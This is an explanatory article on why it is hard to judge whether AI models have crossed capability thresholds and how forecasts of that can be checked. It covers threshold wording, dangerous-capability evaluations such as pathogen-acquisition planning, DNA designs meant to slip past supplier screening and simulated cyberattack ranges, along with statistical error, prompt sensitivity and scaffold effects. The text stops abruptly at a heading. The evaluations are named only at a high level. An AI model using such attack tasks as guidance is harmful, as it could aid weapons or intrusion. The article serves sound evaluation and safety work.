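# Why it can be unclear whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold, and how forecasts can be judged when it is

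## Thresholds, forecasts and the tests that are meant to settle them

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI developer's policy, or a law, requires extra safety measures. A model crosses the threshold when its capability, under stated conditions, is at or above that level. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must take certain precautions, such as guarding the model against theft or blocking some kinds of request. Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, argued in a 2025 call for proposals that such if-then commitments suit people who disagree about how fast AI will advance, because developers have to act only once a model has the dangerous ability. It also worried that the commitments need accurate tests and that the existing tests were not mature enough to support them.

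Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other large developers have written thresholds into their published safety policies. These policies served as a foundation for later regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

A forecast is an estimate, made before anyone can test a model, of how likely it is to cross a threshold, or of when some model will. Safeguards take time to build, so a developer that waits for the test result may not have them ready in time. Some rules, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, already call for such forecasts. Once the model exists, an evaluation (one or more tests meant to measure what a model can do) is supposed to show whether the forecast was right. It often can't, partly because of how developers word the thresholds.

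### Two thresholds in words

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a threshold for the misuse of biology and chemistry. It covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

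Under the same policy, Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated AI research as met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" for no more than five times what the human staff cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, meaning that Anthropic sees or expects twice the normal rate and the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason. The policy defines twice the rate as two normal years of progress in one. If developers in a normal year use three times more computing power and make their methods three times more efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, so two years' progress is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since that need not double the rate of progress.

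That definition is precise by the standards of the field, yet Anthropic revised it twice within five months. The February wording could mean either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April the company clarified that it meant the rate of progress. In July it addressed a harder case, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other things slow it down, so the overall pace stays flat. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, and remarked that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Someone who forecast in March that a model would cross the threshold by the end of the year would have been predicting a slightly different event from the one Anthropic was checking for in August.

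### From words to a pass mark

People have to turn the phrase "significantly help" into tasks before they can test a model against it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the usual method. Experts write out how an attack might unfold and identify the steps where a novice would get stuck, such as those that require practical laboratory skill. The developer then tests whether the model can get a novice past those steps. A more direct but more expensive method is to have novices work through a simulation of the main steps, with and without the model, and compare how often they succeed.

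The direct method comes closest to the threshold's wording, but it does not fully settle whether a model has crossed it. If 10% of the novices succeed without the model and 16% succeed with it, somebody still has to judge whether six percentage points is significant help, and more data would not remove the need for that judgement. The novices are also working on a safe stand-in for the weapon, in a setting that an attacker would not have.

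Most evaluations are further from the wording than this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document that the company published in September with its model Claude Mythos 5.1, describes three automated tests for the threshold on helping novices:

- In two long virology tasks the model has to plan how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish. Anthropic treats an end-to-end score above 0.80 as notable.
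- In a set of virology questions with images, the mark is the average score of human experts, 0.221.
- In a DNA design test the model has to design fragments that assemble into a virus and slip past the screening that DNA suppliers use. The lower of two levels of concern requires the model to meet all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens by at least one method.

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the long tasks and 0.58 on the questions. On DNA design, it met all five criteria for one pathogen out of ten. It passed the mark on two of the three tests, though on one of the long tasks the margin was 0.01. Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold and handled the model as though they did.

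Some of the threshold's meaning has been lost by this stage. The words "significantly help" don't imply a cutoff of 0.80 rather than 0.75 or 0.85, and at 0.85 one of the two long tasks would have had the opposite result. The tasks are also proxies, so they need what Open Philanthropy calls construct validity, which means that high scores should go with high performance in the real world and low scores with poor performance. Anthropic doubts that its DNA test has this property. The automatic grader may reject some approaches that would work and pass some designs that would never yield a functioning virus, and the company plans to drop the test. A model that beats the experts on the image questions has shown knowledge, but not that it could get a beginner through months of laboratory work.

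Asking human experts to judge the model directly avoids the proxy, but the experts may disagree. Anthropic had specialists rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third expert gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

A test can also be better at showing that a model lacks an ability than at showing that it has one. A model that clearly lacks a skill needed to make a weapon can't do the whole task, but a model with that skill may still lack other things the task requires. Anthropic describes two of its tests for a more demanding biology threshold, on designing and predicting biological sequences, as necessary but insufficient indicators. A score above the cutoff on such a test is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish that the model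 has crossed the threshold.

The AI research threshold hardly has a pass mark any more. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated research tasks, and the company did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on internal measures of the pace of research. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company had based its judgement primarily on a survey of 16 employees. In February, Anthropic (2026) conceded in its public log of policy changes that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". That threshold was an earlier, lower one for automating the work of entry-level researchers.

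### Capability, score, decision and forecast

Much confusion about missed forecasts comes from failing to distinguish what the model can do, how it scored on tests, what the developer decided, and what someone predicted.

What a model can do depends on the conditions, which include its version, the tools it has, the safeguards in place and the amount of computing it may use. For example, Anthropic sells the model underlying Mythos 5.1 as Claude Fable 5.1 too, with safeguards that block dangerous requests in biology, so the two would give a would-be attacker very different amounts of help. Results also depend on how much effort testers put into elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. In a test on designing RNA sequences, Anthropic first gave Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the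 small units of text that models read and write. It then allowed 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports of earlier attempts by another model. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the second set-up, so any claim about its capability at this task has to specify which set-up was used.

A measured score is evidence about a capability, but the two can differ widely. In June METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates developers' models from outside, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's ability. The scores didn't establish one, and METR would have needed more hard tasks to do so. It relied instead on trends and a little information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) made a similar judgement in November about a successor,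 Mythos 5.2. It was "uncertain" but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

A developer's official decision, meaning what it declares and does, may follow from a belief that the model crossed a threshold or only from a lack of proof that it didn't. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its coming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems with no human help. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new standard, without finding that Astra was at the Critical level. Developers have good reasons to act as a precaution, but such decisions are poor evidence of whether a model crossed the threshold.

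The forecast comes before all of this and can be quite informal. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale, so that the tests would give warning well before a model developed dangerous capabilities. The company found that its techniques could not support confident predictions about such a buffer, so it relied on rough ones. In 2024 it replaced the number with a requirement for "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would change a model's performance. A probability such as 10% is easier to check than an informal estimate, provided someone can establish what happened.

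An invented example shows how the four can differ. In January a developer gives a 10% chance that its next model will cross a threshold for helping novices in biology. It specifies that the model will be tested with safeguards off, web search on and two million tokens for each task. The evaluation has 50 tasks and a pass mark of 40. In September the model solves 39. The safety team notes that the model refused to attempt a few tasks and that with a better prompt it might have solved one or two more. The developer decides it can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, and applies the stronger safeguards.

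The developer forecast a 10% chance of a crossing, the model scored 78% against a mark of 80%, and the decision was to treat it as if it had crossed the threshold. It is still unclear whether the model has the capability. A journalist who takes the score as the outcome will write that the model stayed below the threshold, as the developer had expected, while one who takes the decision as the outcome will write that the developer thought a crossing unlikely and was wrong within the year.

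### Random and systematic error

Suppose the pass mark in the example is in the right place, so that a model able to solve 80% of such tasks is at the threshold, and that this model would solve 84% at its best, or 42 tasks in 50. The model has then crossed the threshold, but it could still have scored 39 for two quite different reasons.

A model's low score may be bad luck. A model that solves 84% of tasks in the long run will average 42 out of 50, but if each task is an independent draw, it will solve 39 or fewer about one time in six. More testing reduces this random error. The score typically differs from the long-run average by about 5 percentage points with 50 tasks, but by only about 0.5 with 5,000 fresh tasks of the same kind.

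Or the test may have a systematic error that lowers the model's score. If, in every 50 tasks, the model refuses three that it could have solved, its long-run average on this test is 78% instead of 84%. Running 5,000 tasks then makes the team almost certain of the wrong answer, because the score settles at 78% with a margin of about half a point. A badly placed pass mark has the same effect, and so does a grader that rejects sound work. Only changing the test can expose such an error.

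Real evaluations can have both random and systematic errors. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight attempts at the RNA task. On predicting how well sequences would work, the model's average was above the 90th percentile of 57 human participants, and one attempt beat the best of them. A tester who ran the task only once could therefore have concluded either that the model outperformed every participant or that it outperformed only most of them. Refusals caused a systematic error by lowering scores in several of the biology tests, so Anthropic used an earlier version of the model, with its safeguards removed, for some of the results. That version still refused occasionally. Anthropic also suspects that some weaknesses its human testers found were more pronounced in that version than in the finished model, so using it to reduce one systematic error may have introduced another.

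It can be hard to tell which kind of error has affected a score. When Anthropic updated the software behind its virology questions, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. The cause could be chance, the new settings or both. Anthropic did not think the shifts reflected a real difference in dangerous ability, and they could not have changed the verdict because both models scored far above the expert average of 0.221. A shift of three or four points would easily have changed the verdict in the invented example, where the model fell two points short of the mark.

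A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain knows by the next evening whether it rained. Rain wouldn't prove the forecaster wrong, since it should follow one such forecast in ten, but everyone would agree that it had rained. Calling the developer's forecast a miss assumes that the outcome is just as clear, when in September the developer has only a score just under the mark and a decision made as a precaution. Whether the forecast did badly depends on how likely it is that the model really crossed the threshold, which depends on how large each of the errors in the test could have been.

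## Random variation in test scores

Two runs of the same evaluation on the same model will usually produce different scores. One reason is that a language model generates its answer one token at a time, sampling each token at random from the likely continuations. In a long task, a different token early on can lead to a different plan, which then affects the rest of the attempt.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs when models use tools to work through tasks. They tested three open-weight models on the same 500 software tasks, using two scaffolds (the software that supplies a model's tools and memory) and two settings for the randomness of the models' outputs. They ran each combination of model, scaffold and setting ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the combination, the best of the ten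 scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points above the worst.

Setting the randomness to zero did not help stabilize the scores. In principle, the model then always picks the most likely token, but rounding in the chips' arithmetic and the way servers group requests still produce small differences. One model's ten scores at the zero setting ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The setting can also change what is being tested. Another model, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4% in one scaffold at its recommended setting and 20.4% at zero.

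Scores also depend on which tasks the testers happened to choose. If a test has fifty tasks, a different fifty of the same kind would have been a little easier or harder for the model. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the tasks in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar tasks. Capability thresholds concern generalized accuracy, because the worry is about what a model can do in general, not only on the test. The grader adds further variation, especially when it is another language model.

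### The standard error, and a test with 40 tasks

The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a score and the model's long-run success rate. If each task is an independent pass or fail, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. For a success rate of 55%, it is 7.9 percentage points with 40 tasks and 2.5 points with 400, so ten times as many tasks make the score only about three times as precise.

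Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this formula and several refinements to AI evaluation, and recommended reporting the standard error beside every score. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. If the method works as intended, about 95 out of 100 such intervals will contain the true rate.

The formula covers random variation both from run to run and from the choice of tasks, while repeats of a fixed test show only the first. DeepSWE-preview's ten scores around 31.4% had a standard deviation of 1.0 point, but the formula gives 2.1 points for a test of 500 tasks. The repeats alone would therefore make the test seem about twice as precise as it is.

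Suppose a model would solve 55% of all tasks of a certain kind and the threshold is 50%, so the model has crossed it. Testers give the model 40 tasks, once each, and will declare a crossing if it solves at least 20. The chance of exactly k successes is C(40, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(40 − k), where C(40, k) is the number of ways to pick k tasks out of 40. Summing this over k from 0 to 19 gives 21%, so the test wrongly returns "not crossed" about one time in five. With 400 tasks and a mark of 200, the chance of this error is 2%.

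| True success rate | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict, 40 tasks | Wrong verdict, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | not crossed | 32% | 2.5% |
| 51% | crossed | 39% | 33% |
| 55% | crossed | 21% | 2% |
| 60% | crossed | 7% | under 0.01% |

A model with a true success rate of 51% is harder to classify than one at 55%. Even with 400 tasks, the testers would wrongly conclude a third of the time that it had not crossed the threshold. They would need about 6,700 tasks to reduce that to 5%, compared with about 250 for the model at 55%. On a short test, the exact pass rule also matters. If the testers had required more than half the tasks instead of at least half, a score of exactly 20 out of 40 would have been a fail, and the chance of wrongly concluding that the 55% model had not crossed the threshold would have been 32% instead of 21%.

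### More runs or more tasks

Good tasks are expensive to write, so it is tempting to run the existing ones again. This helps, but only up to a point. Miller splits the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) into two parts:

(V + W/K) / n

V is the variance between tasks, which exists because some are easier for the model than others. W is the average variance from one attempt to the next at the same task, and K is the number of attempts at each task. More attempts per task reduce W/K but do not change V.

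In Miller's example, the model's chances of success on different tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds. On such a test, running 40 tasks once each gives a standard error of 7.9 points. Running each task ten times reduces it to 5.0 points, while using the same 400 attempts on 400 different tasks reduces it to 2.5. Even unlimited repeats of the 40 tasks would be no better than running 120 tasks once each. An analyst who treats ten attempts at each of 40 tasks as 400 independent results will report a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 5.0.

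Tasks that come in related groups cause a similar problem. If five tasks take place in the same simulated network, a model that misunderstands the network may fail all five. The corrected standard error is

√(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ dᵢdⱼ)

where SE is the ordinary standard error, d is a task's score minus the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different tasks in the same group. If the scores within a group are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and little changes. If they are always identical, each group is worth a single task. Forty tasks in eight groups of five would then count as eight tasks, and the standard error for a model at 55% would be 17.6 points instead of 7.9. Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on a real reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

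### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

Tests of dangerous capabilities are often much smaller than reading tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has two "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

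An exact interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. For six successes in ten, the lower end is 26%, because a model with that success rate would get six or more only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 88%, because a model with that rate would get six or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For three successes in ten, the interval runs from 7% to 65%.

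If a policy set its threshold at a 50% success rate on The Last Ones, neither model's result would settle whether that model had crossed it, because both intervals contain 50%. The results also don't establish that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5 at this range. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty attempts, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would have come up 37% of the time. The intervals account only for chance variation between attempts at this one network, so they don't show how well either model would do on others.

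Every earlier model had failed at Cooling Tower, but a run of failures is weaker evidence of inability than it seems. A model with a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt will fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time.

With only ten attempts, the ordinary interval of 1.96 standard errors either side is unreliable because it relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the estimated standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, and consider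 the exact interval wider than necessary.

| Result | Ordinary 95% interval | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2–58% | 11–60% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 30–90% | 31–83% | 26–88% |
| 10 of 10 | 100–100% | 72–100% | 69–100% |

The dispute over methods is worthwhile, but for a result of 6 out of 10, the choice of method moves the ends of the interval by only a few percentage points. All three intervals are more than 50 points wide.

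### Average success and success at least once

The cyber range results do show that Mythos Preview can complete both attacks, because a single success at each is enough to show that. Whether a model has crossed a threshold can depend on whether the threshold requires it to succeed at least once or to succeed reliably. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts at a task has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵), and a 97% chance in ten. If the threshold is 50%, the model falls short when judged by its average success rate, but easily passes when judged by its chance of at least one success in five attempts.

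Across a whole test, the difference is usually smaller than this calculation suggests. In one set-up that Bjarnason and colleagues used, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If every task had had the same 34.4% chance, the model would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts. But it solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and retries help mainly with the tasks in between. Still, with a pass mark of 50%, the model passes if a task counts as solved after one success in five attempts, and falls well short by the other two measures.

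The right measure depends on the danger. An attacker who can retry easily, and can tell when an attempt has worked, needs only one success. If a failed attempt would alert the defenders or use up scarce materials, the average is more informative. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, so they are closer to the first case. But if any success in k attempts counts, almost any task with a non-zero chance of success will count as solved when k is large enough. A forecast therefore has to specify the measure and k in advance, or whoever runs the test can choose the verdict afterwards.

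### False crossings from repeated testing

Random variation can also make a model that is below the threshold appear to have crossed it. A model with a true success rate of 45% has a 2.5% chance of solving at least 200 out of 400 tasks by luck. Developers often test several checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during or after training. If a developer tests ten checkpoints that are all at 45%, using fresh tasks each time, the chance that at least one passes is more than one in five. With only 40 tasks per test, the chance of a false crossing is 85% even with five checkpoints.

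Reusing the same tasks makes the checkpoints' scores rise and fall together, so the chance that at least one passes by luck grows more slowly as more are tested. But if those tasks happen to suit the model, checkpoint after checkpoint will pass, and their agreement will look like confirmation that the model has crossed the threshold.

A developer could compensate by raising the mark from 200 successes out of 400 to 209, which would hold the total risk of a false alarm over ten independent tests to about 2%. But a model with a true success rate of 55% would then fail 12% of the time instead of 2%. Where missing a dangerous capability is worse than a false alarm, it makes more sense to keep the lower mark and retest any checkpoint that reaches it, using new tasks.

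The effect of using several tests depends on how their results are combined. If a safe model has a 10% chance of passing each of three independent tests, and passing any one counts as a crossing, the chance of a false crossing is 27%. A rule that requires success on every item, like the one in Anthropic's DNA design test, can instead miss a real crossing. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent items would pass all ten only 35% of the time.

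If someone predicts that at least one model in the whole industry will cross a threshold by the end of the year, every extra model and every extra test is another chance for the forecast to come true by accident.

### Errors in the grader

The examples so far have assumed that the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose that in the 400-task test it rejects one in ten correct solutions and never accepts an incorrect one. The model with a true success rate of 55% will then score 49.5% on average, and its chance of being wrongly judged not to have crossed the threshold rises from 2% to 56%. In general, if a grader rejects a share r of correct solutions and accepts a share a of incorrect ones, a model with a true success rate of p will score p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a on average.

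To estimate r and a, people have to mark some of the answers by hand. Standard advice is now to check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample. This advice appears, for instance, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Many researchers make this check, find that the machine's marks mostly match the human ones, and then analyse the machine's marks as if people had given them.

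High agreement between an AI grader and people does not rule out false findings. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found in simulations that, for many common measures of agreement on numerical ratings, the risk of a false finding was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". A grader can agree with people about nearly every answer and still have a slight bias towards, say, longer ones. Over hundreds of answers, a small but consistent bias can look like a real difference between two models.

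Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference. Its simplest form takes the machine's average mark over the whole test and adds the average difference between the human and machine marks on the sample that people graded. This removes the bias on average, but the correction has a random error of its own. In the example above, a correction based on 50 hand-marked solutions would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, more than the 2.5 points that come from having only 400 tasks. AISI has published another approach, which uses a single regression model to estimate the grader's reliability and answer the main research question.

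### From a verdict to a probability

In *HiBayES*, a statistical framework developed at AISI, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) imagine a threshold of 25% correct answers and ask whether a score of 24.9% would be entirely harmless and 25.1% risky. They would rather avoid a sharp cutoff, and argue that developers should judge such cases by probabilities.

A Bayesian analysis can estimate the probability that a model has crossed a threshold. The analyst starts with a prior, meaning how plausible each success rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. If the threshold is a 50% success rate, a model that scores 19 out of 40 would officially be judged not to have crossed it. But if every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, there is still a 38% chance that the model's true rate is at least 50%.

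The framework is also hierarchical: it estimates the model's ability on several groups of tasks at once and uses the results from each group to help estimate the others. If a group has only a few tasks, its estimate moves partway towards the results for related groups. Luettgau and colleagues recommend this particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where ordinary methods tend to become unreliable.

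A hierarchical model can also stop a large group of questions from dominating the overall score. In their data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding questions right and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, because there are over five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate is midway between the two group scores, at around two thirds. If the pass mark were 70%, the model would pass on the pooled average and fail on the hierarchical estimate, even though the random error in both group scores is small.

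These methods depend on assumptions that can be wrong in the cases that matter most. If a model is unusually good at one dangerous skill but is tested on only a few tasks for it, a hierarchical analysis may pull the estimate down towards the model's more ordinary results on other skills. People can also disagree about the prior. Luettgau and colleagues fairly respond that a stated prior is at least open to criticism, but a developer that had forecast a 10% chance of a crossing might sincerely choose a prior that makes a crossing look unlikely. The result would then confirm the forecast partly because of that choice.

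### How often developers report uncertainty

Most published scores come with no measure of random error. Arawjo cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. There is less evidence on developers' system cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three of the most detailed cards from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three gave results for a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind's included labelled confidence intervals. It left out the human scores that the other two gave.

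*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that when developers do draw error bars on their charts, the bars almost always show one standard error either side of the score. That range contains the true rate only about 68% of the time, so a reader who mistakes it for a 95% interval will think the score is about twice as precise as it is.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for a wide range of models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, the reports omitted at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum output length. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and test. For those pairs, the developers gave none of these settings, and the outsiders gave 17% of them on average.

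Reuel and colleagues compared scores in 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported the same measure, and in 52% of them the scores differed by more than 5%. They did not adjust for sampling error, so some of the differences may be due to chance and others to how the test was run. Without the settings or a standard error, a reader can't tell which.

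## Sensitivity to prompts, test set-up and model version

Before running an evaluation, testers must decide how to word the instructions, what software and computing power to give the model, how to count refusals and which version of the model to use. Other competent testers could decide differently and get a different score. The resulting errors are systematic, so repeating the same test won't reveal them.

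### How much the wording matters

Older language models could be extremely sensitive to the layout of a prompt. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and capital letters. The accuracy of the open-weight model LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. The effect persisted in larger models and when prompts included more worked examples. How well a format worked for one model was also a poor predictor of how well it worked for another, so giving every model the same prompt did not make a comparison fair.

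Some of this sensitivity came from the grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 differently worded prompts, and compared conventional grading with grading by another language model. Conventional graders often look for the answer in a fixed format, or compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under conventional grading ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. On mathematics problems, a conventional grader that could recognise equivalent expressions was about as stable as the language model.

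A model's average score can stay stable even when its results on many individual questions change. Human graders checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a harder science test, under all 12 prompts. The model was right every time or wrong every time on only 52% of the questions. Such changes largely cancel out over hundreds of questions, but they may not in a dangerous-capability test with a dozen tasks.

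*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) found that changing the prompt had very little effect on the scores of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Eight of these models answered 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts: a plain question, detailed instructions to reason like an expert, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Scores near 100% have little room to vary, so this is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. But the scores of two small models, which got around 60%, also varied by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

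One of those small models had seemed very sensitive to the prompt on a shorter test of 77 questions, where it scored 53%, 60% and 70% under the three prompts. The difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared in the larger set. Some reported prompt sensitivity is probably random variation of this kind.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in *Brittlebench*. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers, and recorded how far accuracy fell under the worst change of each type. The worst changes to individual words, such as typos and extra spaces, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. Paraphrases are more relevant here, because a careful tester would not leave typos in a prompt. The worst paraphrases lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7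 for GPT-5.

Those figures probably overstate the effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once, so they could not separate that effect from chance, and picking the worst of several variants exaggerates any drop. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but that may not fully explain why their results differ from Ku's. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss from the most damaging word-level changes fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

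Rewording a multiple-choice test seems to change a strong model's average score by a point or two at most, provided the model has room to reason and the grader is good. A change that small matters only when the score is close to the threshold. There is much less evidence about how wording affects results on long tasks where a model uses tools, and thresholds often depend on these tasks.

### The average prompt or the best one

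Testers can treat prompts as a sample, much as they treat tasks. In the notation of *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), a model attempts J tasks with each of several prompt templates, and the score for template i is

Sᵢ = (1/J) × Σⱼ Yᵢⱼ

where Yᵢⱼ is 1 if the model gets task j right with template i and 0 if it doesn't. The tester reports how the scores are spread, for example the median and the top and bottom tenths. Running every combination is expensive, so the paper proposes estimating the spread from a small fraction of them, such as 5%.

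A published score based on one default prompt can fall anywhere in that spread. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) gives examples from embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and comparison. Some reported scores were near the top of the range for equivalent prompts, and others were near or below the bottom.

Suppose that a model's long-run scores on equivalent prompts average 48%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the threshold is 50%. A tester who picks one prompt at random has a 25% chance of picking one that puts the model at or above the threshold, however many tasks the test has. With 400 tasks, the standard error of 2.5 points from the tasks combines with the 3 points from the prompt to give a total of 3.9 points. Adding tasks reduces only the error from the tasks, but averaging over 12 prompts cuts the error from the prompt to 0.9 points.

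Whether a model counts as having crossed the threshold can depend on how its results on different prompts are combined. This model has not crossed it on average over the 12 prompts, but almost certainly has on its best prompt. There is a 97% chance that at least one of the 12 reaches 50%, and the best will typically be at about 53%. *MEQA* (2025), a framework for rating benchmarks, gives low marks to benchmarks that report only the best prompt and high marks to those that report both the best and the average.

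As with repeated attempts, the best result is usually more relevant when assessing misuse, while the average is more relevant for work that must be reliable. But the highest of many scores is partly due to luck. If all 12 prompts were equally good, with a true success rate of 48%, and the tester ran each on 400 fresh tasks, the highest score would be about 52% on average. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to choose prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report the score on another.

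### The software and computers around the model

Changing the scaffold can change a score more than rewording the prompt usually does. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). If the threshold were 50%, the model would have crossed it only in Claude Code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a smaller gap for the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with 52.1% in one scaffold and 57.8% in another. One scaffold used 65 times as many input tokens as the other.

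A small test can make the effect of changing the set-up look bigger than it is. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points, but that was a difference of only four tasks out of 15. Random variation in a single trial was about 13 points.

A scaffold may help some models more than others, so testers can't correct for its effect by adding a fixed allowance. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently models ranked across different scaffolds, with higher values meaning more consistent rankings. The result was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, although the lower estimate was very uncertain. The paper recommends testing a model in several scaffolds if the aim is to learn about the model itself.

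Even the computer's memory limit can affect a model's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares Terminal-Bench 2.0 results under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. At the strictest setting, the system stopped a task as soon as it used more than its recommended resources, and infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks. With no limit, errors fell to 0.5% and the model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

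Fewer crashes explained only some of that gain. Up to about three times the recommended resources, extra memory mostly prevented crashes on tasks the model would have failed anyway. Beyond that, it let the model solve tasks in ways that were impossible before, such as installing large software packages. A tight limit therefore favours models that write efficient code, and a generous one favours models that can use more resources, so neither setting gives the model's "real" score.

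### Faults that lower a score

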